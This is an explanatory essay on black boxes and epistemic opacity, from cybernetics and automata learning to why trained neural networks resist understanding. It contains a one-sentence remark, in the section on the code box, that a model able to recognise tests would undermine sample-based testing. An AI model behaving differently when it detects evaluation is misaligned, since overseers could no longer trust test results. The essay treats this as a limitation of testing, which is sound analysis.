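# Black boxes and opaque learned systems: what it means not to understand a process, and what follows for trusting AI

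## What is a black box?

A black box is a process that someone describes only by its inputs and outputs, either because they don't know how it works inside or because that doesn't matter for their purpose. The term began in electrical engineering. People now use it for brains, markets, government offices and especially artificial intelligence, where the programs that write text and recognise images use billions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should trust such a program without understanding it, and much of the disagreement is about what "not understanding" means.

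A door handle is a black box to a small child. The child pushes the handle down, sees the latch slide back, and with practice learns to open doors without ever seeing the spindle and spring that connect the handle to the latch. The example comes from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) has a chapter on black boxes.

An exact definition needs a set of inputs that someone can set, a set of outputs that someone can observe, and a relation between them. If x(t) is the input at time t and y(t) the output, the relation is a rule F that takes the history of the input up to now and gives the present output:

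$$y(t) = F\big[x(s) : s \le t\big]$$

History matters because the same press of a ballpoint pen's button pushes the point out one time and draws it back the next. A person who treats the pen as a black box makes claims only about F, not about the cam inside. They also choose which inputs and outputs to consider, because, as Ashby points out, every real system has indefinitely many of both. Warming the pen, for example, is also an input, but people are rarely interested in it.

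Ashby shows what such a rule looks like on paper. He imagines a box with two input settings, α and β, and four output positions, f, g, h and j, and an experimenter who writes down seventeen successive readings. Sorting them by what followed what gives this table, in which each cell holds the next output:

| Input | Output now f | Output now g | Output now h | Output now j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
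| β | h | (no reading) | h | f |

In the record, whenever the input is α and the output is h, the next output is j. One cell of the table is empty because the input was never β while the output was g. The table is all the experimenter knows about the box, and it would look the same whether the box contained cogwheels or valves.

### From circuit theory to cybernetics

Engineers worked in this way before they had the phrase. In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described a circuit with one pair of terminals on each side by its voltage equations alone. In today's notation, for a circuit of resistors, coils and capacitors at a single frequency, they are

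$$V_1 = Z_{11}I_1 + Z_{12}I_2, \qquad V_2 = Z_{21}I_1 + Z_{22}I_2$$

where the V's are the voltages across the two pairs of terminals and the I's the currents flowing into them. An engineer can find the four Z values by measuring at the terminals. Another circuit with the same four values can take the first one's place in a telephone line, even if its parts are quite different. Wilhelm Cauer, also in Germany, ran the procedure backwards between 1926 and 1941: he started from the relation between input and output that he wanted and worked out circuits that would have it.

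The term "black box" spread during the Second World War. Radar engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put amplifiers, receivers and filters into black-speckled cases, and they probably made the phrase popular. Also at MIT, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was designing an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used an enemy aircraft's track to estimate where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener could not observe the pilot's mind, so he treated the pilot as another device whose next move could be predicted statistically from its measurable past. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces how Wiener extended this model to the Allied gunner, then to human feedback systems in general, and finally to the universe. Cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines, developed from these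 extensions.

Ashby heard about the problem from Wiener. *Black box, problem of the*, ashby.info's index to Ashby's private journals, places his first thoughts on a theory of the black box in 1951, one page after a note on meeting Wiener. By 1954 he had built a black box himself. His 1956 chapter starts with an engineer who has to work out what he can about a sealed box from its terminals. He mentions a literal case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. He then moves to a clinician testing a patient with brain damage and impaired speech, and to a psychologist with a rat in a maze.

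He eventually extends the idea to everything, claiming that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes". A bicycle seems to hide nothing, he argues, yet forces between metal atoms, which nobody sees, ultimately carry the push from pedal to wheel. Taken literally, this makes the term useless, because it no longer distinguishes some objects from others. The bicycle does support a narrower and more useful claim, that we can see how a thing works at one level of detail without seeing how it works at the next level down. Cyclists and even bicycle mechanics rarely need that lower level.

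The philosopher Mario Bunge took the abstraction furthest in a 1963 article called "A General Black Box Theory". His postulates allow the response to depend nonlinearly on the stimulus (doubling the stimulus need not double the response), and he works through a box that transmits perfectly, one that damps and one that amplifies. The theory applies to physical, biological and social systems because it leaves out both the structure of the box and the nature of its inputs and outputs, and Bunge himself calls it superficial for that reason. In *Phenomenological Theories*, he likens scientific theories to boxes with dials on the outside and pieces on the inside. The dials are quantities that people can observe, such as the motion of a visible body, and the pieces are hypothetical quantities, such as atomic weight. He gives thermodynamics and stimulus-response psychology as examples of theories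 that people praise for using only the dials.

### White boxes and grey boxes

The opposite term, "white box", comes from the preface Wiener wrote in 1961 for the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He used it for a circuit whose builder has fixed the relation between input and output in advance, following a definite structural plan. People now use it more loosely for any process whose inner workings they know in full, and they call a process a grey box when they know its workings in part. A car mechanic who understands the engine but swaps its electronic control unit as a sealed part is working on a grey box.

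Wiener wanted white boxes in order to copy black ones. His method is to feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown circuit and into a bank of white boxes. He chooses the white boxes so that the outputs of any two different ones, multiplied together and averaged over time, come to zero, while the average square of each output is one. Suppose that the unknown circuit's output y is some weighted sum of the white boxes' outputs φ. Then each coefficient is simply an average that an instrument can measure:

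$$y(t) = \sum_k c_k\,\varphi_k(t), \qquad c_k = \overline{y(t)\,\varphi_k(t)}$$

This works because multiplying y by one white box's output and averaging removes every term of the sum except that box's term. Feedback can set each white box's coefficient automatically. The finished bank then does what the black box does "even though its internal structure may be vastly different", as Wiener puts it, so someone can understand the copy completely without knowing the original's internal structure.

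*Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces the concept from an unnamed scheme of inputs and outputs, through digital representations of the human brain, to white boxes that might replicate black ones. Petrick connects the term's many meanings with the cyberneticians' different goals. The term still has several meanings, so two people who call the same system a black box today may have quite different complaints about it.

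### Boxes nobody can open, and boxes nobody bothers to open

Sometimes people can't see inside a black box. The person who had to decide about the bomb-sight could not open it, and Wiener had no access to the enemy pilot's thoughts. In other cases people could look inside but don't, because the thing works. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called this blackboxing. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999) he described it as "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs well, or scientists regard a fact as settled, people focus on the inputs and outputs, so the more a technology succeeds, the more obscure it becomes. A chemist who reads a temperature off a digital thermometer doesn't think about the physics of the sensor until two thermometers disagree.

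In black-box testing, a software tester deliberately avoids reading a program's source code, even if it is available. The tester uses the program's specification to write down some inputs and the outputs they should give, then runs the program to check them. For a program that identifies leap years, 2024 should give yes and 2023 no. The tester would also try 1900 (no) and 2000 (yes), because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A tester who hasn't read the code does not share the programmer's assumptions and may try a case the programmer forgot, but may also run ten tests on one branch of the program and none on another.

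The difference matters when something goes wrong. A software team whose program fails a black-box test can read the code, and the chemist can request the thermometer's circuit diagram. Wiener had no such option with the pilot, however willing he was to look.

Whether something is a black box also depends on who is looking at it. The sealed bomb-sight was a black box to the person deciding on its repair, but a white box to the firm that had designed it and kept the drawings. Users of a machine usually know what the buttons do, a repairer knows more, and the maker has a plan that accounts for every part. Brains and rats come without such a plan. Until recently, engineers could assume that anything they had built came with one, but neural networks do not.

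### How a neural network comes to do what it does

Wiener's preface already describes a step in their direction, a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had worked on at IBM. The programmer lists considerations that matter in the game, such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility, and gives each a provisional weighting. The program then picks the move with the highest total. From time to time it reviews won and lost games and recalculates the weightings to fit the results better. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours it could beat its programmer. A person still chose what to count, and only the weightings came from the games. In a modern neural network, training largely determines what to count as well.

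A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations done by units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant. It then makes a small adjustment to the sum, commonly replacing a negative value with zero, and passes it on. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. After training, the weights (a term that usually includes the constants) stay the same for every input, while the numbers that neurons pass on, called activations, are recalculated each time.

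Three neurons are enough for a staircase lamp with a switch at the top and a switch at the bottom, which lights when exactly one of them is up. Write a and b for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The first layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the second has one, whose output y should be 1 for "lit" and 0 for "dark":

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

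| Switches up | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network consists of nine numbers: four weights of 1 in the first layer, output weights of 1 and −2, and the constants 0, −1 and 0. It is small enough for a reader to see how it works. One neuron counts the switches that are up, and the other is active only when both are up. The output neuron subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's, so the result is 0 when both switches are up.

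Nobody has to find the −2 by thinking, however. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight w a little in the direction that shrinks the error. With E for the squared error and η for a small step size, the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Real training changes all the layers together, using a procedure called backpropagation that works backwards from the output to calculate how the error changes with each weight. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the first layer and the constants are already right and stay fixed, and that the two output weights start at 1 and −1.5. With both switches up, the output is 1 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, but it should be 0. The two derivatives are 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so with η = 0.1 the weights move to 0.8 and −1.6,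 and the output for this example drops to 0.

But the correction has made another case wrong, because the network now gives 0.8 instead of 1 with one switch up. The next example, with only the first switch up, raises the first weight to 0.84, and the example after that raises it to 0.872. The case with both switches up is then slightly wrong again. The corrections get smaller, and after forty rounds through the four switch positions the weights have reached about 0.99 and −1.98.

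A programmer wrote the correction rule, decided on three neurons and chose the measure of error. The program then set the weights using the examples. If the examples had described a lamp that lights only when both switches are up, the same program would have moved the two output weights towards 0 and 1. In this sense the data specify what a learned model does, through a procedure that the programmer wrote.

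A language model is a neural network of this kind whose input is text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training follows the same rule as for the lamp: the network processes a passage from a large collection of writing, and the correction shifts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Companies usually train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions as an assistant would. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights, while the staircase lamp's network has nine. OpenAI has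 all of GPT-3's weights on file, but it has no drawing that labels each part with its purpose, as the bomb-sight's maker did.

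## How much can inputs and outputs alone reveal about a process?

People without a drawing of a machine can still press its buttons and watch what happens. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out how much this method can reveal. His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. A retractable ballpoint pen is one such machine, with two states, point out and point in. The experimenter may choose any inputs but may not open the machine.

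Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine unless something limits the number of its states. Whatever the experimenter has tried, some other machine would have given the same readings and would behave differently later. For example, the seventeen readings from which Ashby drew up his table also fit a box with a counter inside, which follows the table for seventeen steps and then stays at f forever. An eighteenth reading can rule out that box, but not a box whose counter runs to eighteen.

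A machine needs internal states to count, so a limit on the number of states also limits how long a difference can stay hidden. Suppose a machine has n states, and some sequence of inputs would give different outputs depending on which of two states it starts in. Moore showed that a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs is then enough to tell those two states apart.

We can see why by sorting the states into groups by what one input reveals, then splitting the groups by what two inputs reveal, then three, and so on. If a round splits nothing, no later round will either, because a longer sequence is one input followed by a shorter sequence that doesn't split any group further. So each round adds at least one group until the splitting stops. The first round leaves at least two groups and there can't be more than n, so the splitting must be over by round n − 1.

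The same reasoning gives a way to identify a machine that the experimenter can reset. Two candidate machines with at most n states each together form one machine with at most 2n states, so any difference between them shows up within 2n − 1 inputs. For a box with two buttons and at most four states, the experimenter needs to try 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven presses. If the limit is forty states, the number of sequences is still finite, but it is 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³, and nobody could try them all.

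### A box with a secret code

Suppose a box has ten digit keys, a reset button and a lamp. The lamp comes on only if someone resets the box and then enters one particular sequence of ten digits. The box needs just twelve states, one for each number of correct digits from zero to ten and one for a trial that has gone wrong. The right ten key presses would distinguish it from a box whose lamp never lights, but an experimenter who doesn't know the code may need ten billion trials to find them, because each failure rules out only one code. At one trial a second, that takes about 317 years. Someone who can read the wiring can find the code without any trials.

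The result depends on what counts as an output. If the box responds slightly later when the first digit is right, later still when the first two are right, and so on, an experimenter with a precise enough stopwatch can find the digits one at a time, in at most a hundred trials.

Language models have far more possible inputs than this box. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who had sent a billion of them a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷, and many real prompts are much longer than 20 tokens.

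Testing a language model is still useful. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and models usually respond in similar ways to similar prompts, so a tester can learn a lot from a small sample. The code box doesn't follow this pattern, because nine correct digits and a wrong one have the same effect as ten wrong ones. A tester who relies on similarity assumes that the model contains nothing like the code box, and a model that can recognise tests would also violate that assumption.

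### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence is wasteful, because earlier answers often show which sequence to try next. The computer scientist Dana Angluin turned this idea into an algorithm called L* ("L star") in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). In L*, a program called the learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks an input sequence and the teacher gives the machine's output for it. With a real box, this means resetting it, pressing the buttons and looking at the lamp. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample, a sequence for which the model and the machine give different outputs.

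*Model Learning*, a set of lecture slides by D'Souza (2020), gives an example that can be pictured as a box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. The lamp is on whenever each button has been pressed an even number of times, so it starts on. The L* algorithm keeps a table with a row for each sequence of presses and a column for each follow-up, and treats two sequences as leading to the same state as long as their rows match.

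1. The learner tries no presses (lamp on), a (off) and b (off), and then aa (on) and ab (off).
2. These five readings fit a model with two states. When the lamp is on, either button turns it off; when it is off, a turns it on and b does nothing. The learner proposes this model, and the teacher gives the counterexample bb, which turns the real lamp back on.
3. The learner now compares a with b. Both leave the lamp off, but a further a turns it on after a and not after b, so they must lead to different states. The learner adds "one more a" as a column and proposes a model with three states.
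4. The teacher replies with abb, after which the real lamp is off and the model's is on. This time the learner finds that b and ab have the same row but react differently to a further b. It adds "one more b" as a column, a fourth state appears, and the teacher accepts the model.

Leaving out rows that repeat a state, the final table is:

| Presses so far | Lamp now | After one more a | After one more b |
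|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | off | off |
| a | off | on | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| a, then b | off | off | off |

For a machine with n states, L* makes at most n proposals, and its running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

That efficiency depends on the equivalence queries. The two-state model was wrong, yet it agreed with every reading the learner had taken. With the code box, the lamp stays off through any feasible number of trials, so the learner proposes a box whose lamp is always off. A teacher would reply with the secret code, and with that and one more counterexample L* can work out the whole box in a few thousand trials. Without a teacher, the learner has to find the code by brute force. The code box therefore proves that no method can learn every small machine efficiently from membership queries alone, even if it knows a limit on the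 number of states.

Real devices don't come with a teacher. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) explains that engineers instead run a finite set of test sequences and accept the proposed model if none of them exposes a difference. The paper points out that passing these tests never makes the model certain unless the engineers assume a limit on the number of states, which is also Moore's condition. With that limit, a complete set of tests exists.

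Models learned from inputs and outputs can still reveal security flaws. One group of researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. They learned a four-state model that exposed a security flaw, and a three-state model of the newer version no longer had it. Another group learned models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card. The models had four to eight states each and revealed no security problems. Finding a flaw is stronger evidence than finding none, because researchers can confirm a flaw by repeating the sequence that triggers it, while the absence of flaws from a learned model is informative about the real card only if the model is right. Radboud University's *Learned models of bank card protocols* cautions that its models "might be incorrect".

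In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin discusses random sampling as another substitute for the teacher. If a model correctly predicts enough randomly drawn cases, it is probably right about most further cases drawn in the same way. By this standard, "the lamp is always off" is an excellent model of the code box because it is wrong about only one code in ten billion, but it fails whenever someone who knows that code enters it.

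### Fitting an equation to measurements

Engineers who study furnaces or aircraft deal with quantities that vary continuously, and they call the fitting of models to such measurements system identification. Suppose that T is how many degrees warmer a room is than the air outdoors, and u is the heater's power in kilowatts. A simple model predicts the next hour's value from this hour's:

$$T_{k+1} = a\,T_k + b\,u_k$$

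The room starts at the outdoor temperature, and the heater runs at 1 kilowatt. After one hour the room is 2 degrees warmer than outdoors, so b = 2. After two hours it is 3.6 degrees warmer, so 3.6 = 2a + 2 and a = 0.8. Real readings contain errors, so engineers take many more and choose the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors.

The equation has no terms for walls or heat, but someone had to decide that only the latest temperature and heater setting matter. An engineer who knew nothing about the process would have no grounds for that decision. If she allowed for the last 24 values of each, she would have to estimate 48 coefficients instead of two, and she would still be assuming that the effects can just be added together.

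In grey-box identification the engineer starts from what she knows about the inside. Heat flows in from the heater and leaks out in proportion to the temperature difference, so

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = u - hT$$

where C is the energy it takes to warm the room by one degree and h is the power that leaks out per degree. Solving this over one hour at constant power gives back the first equation, with a = e^(−h/C) and b = (1 − a)/h. The fitted numbers now have physical meanings. The leak h is 0.2/2 = 0.1 kilowatts per degree, and C comes to about 0.45 kilowatt-hours per degree.

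Knowing the physics helps when the room changes. If the owner adds insulation that halves the leak, the engineer can calculate that 1 kilowatt will eventually keep the room 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature instead of 10. The black-box equation has no term for insulation, so she would have to measure again to use it. But the physical knowledge helps only as far as it is true. If the heater contains a safety switch that cuts the power once the room is 8 degrees warmer than outdoors, both models wrongly predict that the old room will eventually be 10 degrees warmer, and no reading taken before the switch tripped would have revealed the error.

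Some questions about the inside stay open however many readings the engineer takes. Suppose she can switch the heater on and off but doesn't know its power. A room with twice the leak, twice the heat capacity and a heater twice as strong would produce exactly the same temperatures. Engineers say the three quantities are not identifiable from these data, meaning that more than one set of values fits the data equally well.

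### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Vaandrager describes a project at Philips in which engineers replaced old software for starting up and shutting down X-ray equipment, and needed the new version to behave exactly like the old one. They learned a model of each program, compared the models and checked any difference on the programs themselves. They found faults in both programs before installing the new version.

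But agreement between two mechanisms on every case that someone has tried doesn't mean that they agree on all the others. The staircase lamp's network in the previous section works by counting the switches that are up. Here is a network that does the same job by comparing them:

$$g_1 = \max(0,\ a-b), \qquad g_2 = \max(0,\ b-a), \qquad y = g_1 + g_2$$

Neuron g₁ is active when only the first switch is up, and g₂ when only the second is. The last row of the table shows what happens if both switches send a value of 0.5, perhaps because of a wiring fault:

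| First switch a | Second switch b | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who tested all four normal positions could not tell which network was installed or which output to expect from the fault. The networks also behave differently when damaged. If each loses its second neuron, the counting network goes wrong only when both switches are up, and the comparing network goes wrong only when the second switch alone is up. Someone repairing the light therefore needs to know which network is in the wall, even if the people using the stairs don't.

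Other internal differences can't affect the output. If you double every number going into one of these neurons, including its constant, and halve the weight on its output, the network gives the same result for every possible input. Such differences hardly matter for predicting the lamp, but they matter more to researchers who want to explain a network, because rival explanations can fit its behaviour equally well.

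### Beyond the tested cases

Observing a process's inputs and outputs supports claims about the cases observed. If the observer sampled those cases at random, the observations also support a claim about how often the process fails on cases drawn the same way, however it works inside. To say anything about a particular untried input, or about inputs drawn differently, the observer must assume something about how the process works, such as that it has a limited number of states or follows a law of heat flow.

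In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a computer at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, yet its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that people who treat the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample of cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. He argued that the only hope is to stop treating it as a black box and take its structure into account.

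Long multiplication shows how much testing a known structure can save. In binary, a circuit can multiply by adding shifted copies of one number, and it can do the adding with a row of small units. Each unit takes two digits and a carry, all either 0 or 1, so a tester can check all eight combinations. If every unit passes, and the wiring shifts the copies correctly and hands each carry to the next unit, the rules of arithmetic guarantee the right product for all 2⁵⁴ pairs. The guarantee holds only if the circuit contains those units, wired that way, and the tester has to look inside to know that.

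## Why is a trained model opaque when every number in it can be read?

Looking inside the multiplying circuit helps a tester because its design gives every unit a function. A company that has trained a language model can also look inside it. The company can print all the weights, record the activations and repeat runs, so to the company the model isn't a black box in the strict sense. Yet the company's engineers often can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity.

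### Humphreys's definition

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations, not AI. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called many simulations opaque because people can't directly examine or check most of the steps (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Humphreys gave a more general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

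A card game is opaque to a player only until someone explains all the rules. Humphreys thought the processes behind most simulations were essentially opaque, because in practice no person or group can reproduce or understand the computations. He considered this new in science, arguing that before the 1940s theorists could not automate the steps from a theory to its applications in a way that left people unable to follow the details.

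The definition doesn't settle which elements are relevant. Humphreys says this depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes the word "essentially" to describe what particular people can realistically do, not a logical impossibility or a fixed property of the process. On this reading, a process that is essentially opaque to people today might not be so to people with better tools.

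### Two thousand years for one token

A language model with 32 billion weights gives an idea of the scale. If the model uses every weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, a single token takes about 64 billion operations. A person who did one operation a second, day and night, would need about 2,000 years:

$$\frac{64\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 2{,}000\ \text{years}$$

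The result might be the word "the".

Humphreys blames both the speed and the complexity of such computations. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed isn't the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards. Size and complexity make a very large program infeasible to check, since working through every step could take longer than a lifetime.

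But a long calculation need not be opaque. In the heated room described earlier, each hour's temperature follows from the last by the rule T_{k+1} = 0.8T_k + 2. Reaching the thousandth hour takes a thousand steps, but nobody has to follow them, because a formula gives the answer at once:

$$T_k = 10\,(1 - 0.8^k)$$

It also shows that the room levels off 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. Humphreys accepts that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found a solution of this sort, but nobody has found one for a large language model.

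People could also share the work. A hundred thousand of them, each doing one operation a second without a break, would compute the token in just over a week. Gaspard de Prony divided work this way on a smaller scale during the French Revolution, when he organised human computers to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, retells the story from Charles Babbage's 1832 account. These workers needed to understand only their own steps, while a leading mathematician oversaw the whole process and could, in principle, check each step.

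The hundred thousand people computing a token would have no such mathematician. Supervisors could confirm that every sum was right, but nobody would know why the resulting token was "the".

### Following the steps without knowing what they mean

The same thing can happen with a calculation that fits on a napkin. Suppose a bank trains a tiny network on its past loans. The inputs are an applicant's income i, debts d and time at the current address r, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses the loan if the output y is below zero:

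$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.9i - 1.1d + 0.4r + 0.1)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.7i + 0.8d + 1.3r - 0.1)$$

$$y = 1.5h_1 - 2h_2$$

An applicant with i = 0.6, d = 0.5 and r = 0.2 gets h₁ = 0.17, h₂ = 0.14 and y = −0.025, so the bank refuses. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the applicant would not accept any of it as a reason. The number h₂ rises with debts and time at the address and falls with income, and no ordinary word describes that combination.

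We also can't infer much from her result about how the network treats other people. Living at her address for longer would have lowered her output further, but for someone with an income of 0.9 and debts of 0.2, h₂ is zero, and a slightly longer stay raises the output. A patient reader can work this out because the three formulas contain only ten numbers, but nobody can do it by reading a network with billions of them.

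Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and a physicist would still have to find the temperature and the turbulence in it. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, but people don't yet have concepts for much of what a language model computes. If the superposition hypothesis is right, they also can't simply name each neuron, because a network has more features than neurons and the features overlap.

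Creel argues that someone with an image classifier's weights and input could trace an image through thousands of neurons and predict how the network will classify it. They would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each neuron contributed. The philosopher Eric Winsberg takes a similar view of climate models. He considers a model opaque to its makers to the extent that they don't know which of its features account for its successes and failures, even if they can check every step. Doboszewski and Elder apply the same test to simulations of black holes.

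### Different complaints about the same system

People may fail to understand a lender's model for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder list as secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Each calls for a different response. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither helps if experts can't understand the model either. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is secret because it belongs to a company, but Doboszewski and Elder note that, according to its documentation, it isn't too complex to understand.

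The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He calls it decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. These terms separate what Burrell calls scale and complexity. The bank's tiny network is simulatable, since a reader can trace a decision in a minute, but it isn't decomposable, because nobody can say what h₂ stands for. Lipton also uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the training procedure, which even experts lack for neural networks.

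Creel objects that tracing one input is too weak a test for a whole model. A program could be hopelessly tangled except for one path that anyone can follow, the one that immediately prints an error message. She wants to know how the parts work together for any input, and she distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of a particular run, including the hardware and the data. Having one of these doesn't guarantee having another:

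- Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that the rest of the field had missed, although the algorithm was no mystery.
- Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope hanging from a balloon by flipping bits in its electronics. Someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could not discover this without information about that flight.
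- Climate modellers patch their programs with fixes that have no theoretical justification but make the model run. After years of patching, the program may no longer follow the tidy algorithm that its makers had in mind.

The climate example matters for AI because it shows that people can write an opaque program by hand, without machine learning. With a neural network, people usually know the learning algorithm and can read the code, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced.

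The philosopher Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2023) similarly distinguishes training-opacity, which concerns why the data gave the weights their values, from inference-opacity, which concerns why the network gives a certain output for a certain input. They largely agree about training but ask different questions about the trained network. The bank can see that h₂ made the difference in the refused applicant's case, so it can partly answer Søgaard's question about her output. It can't yet answer Boge's question about what the network has learned, because it doesn't know what h₂ tracks among real borrowers.

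### The link between a model and the world

An answer to Boge's question may have to come from outside the network. The philosopher Emily Sullivan compares two image classifiers in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles in photographs, and it outperformed dermatologists on new images. The other infers people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers hoped it would support a theory of how sexual orientation originates. Both are deep neural networks, built in roughly the same way and about equally opaque.

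Sullivan argues that the melanoma classifier nevertheless gives us more understanding of its subject than the face classifier does. Doctors have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance indicates disease, whereas the supposed connection between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Even someone who could explain every neuron of the face classifier would still have to study people to learn whether it had found something about sexual orientation or only about the photographs.

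The comparison is persuasive about what scientists can learn from a model, but what happens inside the model still matters. Medical evidence about moles supports the melanoma classifier only if the classifier responds to the moles and not, for example, to the lighting in cancer clinics. Sullivan recognises this as an internal problem. People have to work out which patterns the network relies on, and its complexity makes it hard to be sure that they have found the right ones. She also argues that the standard for both kinds of evidence should rise with the potential harm from a mistake. Because people have used physiognomy to justify racism and eugenics, she would demand much more evidence for the face classifier before anyone accepted its findings.

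### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl (2026) examine the training process in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. Engineers have complete access to the training program, its settings and the data, which together determine exactly how the weights will change, whereas a meteorologist has only an approximate model of the atmosphere. Stein and Raidl argue that engineers still often can't foresee even the general character of the result without running the program. They attribute this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

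Training is sensitive to where it starts. A simple model of an animal population shows how strong such sensitivity can be. If x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, the next generation's size is 4x(1 − x). After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. In networks, according to Stein and Raidl, the exact starting weights matter less than the method used to draw them at random. Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) trained the same network with two methods that differed in a single parameter, and training settled on a solution with only one of them. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that the choice of method could change the error rate on new cases by up to 12 percentage points.

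The three-neuron network for the staircase lamp can fail in this way too. If all nine of its numbers start at zero, both neurons in the first layer output zero, and the correction for every weight is also zero. Only the output neuron's constant changes, and the output stays close to a half however the switches are set.

Feedback makes the course of training hard to calculate. The correction to one weight depends on the current values of all the others and affects their next corrections. For example, correcting the lamp network's answer for two raised switches spoiled its answer for one. Researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of these changes for networks of realistic size, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. According to Stein and Raidl, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) found that such experiments often favour the result the researchers want to demonstrate,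 and that some findings have not held up when others repeated the work.

The data also affect training in ways that are hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues (2009) taught a network to sort shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moving to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network's performance on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. After training with the altered image, the network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images.

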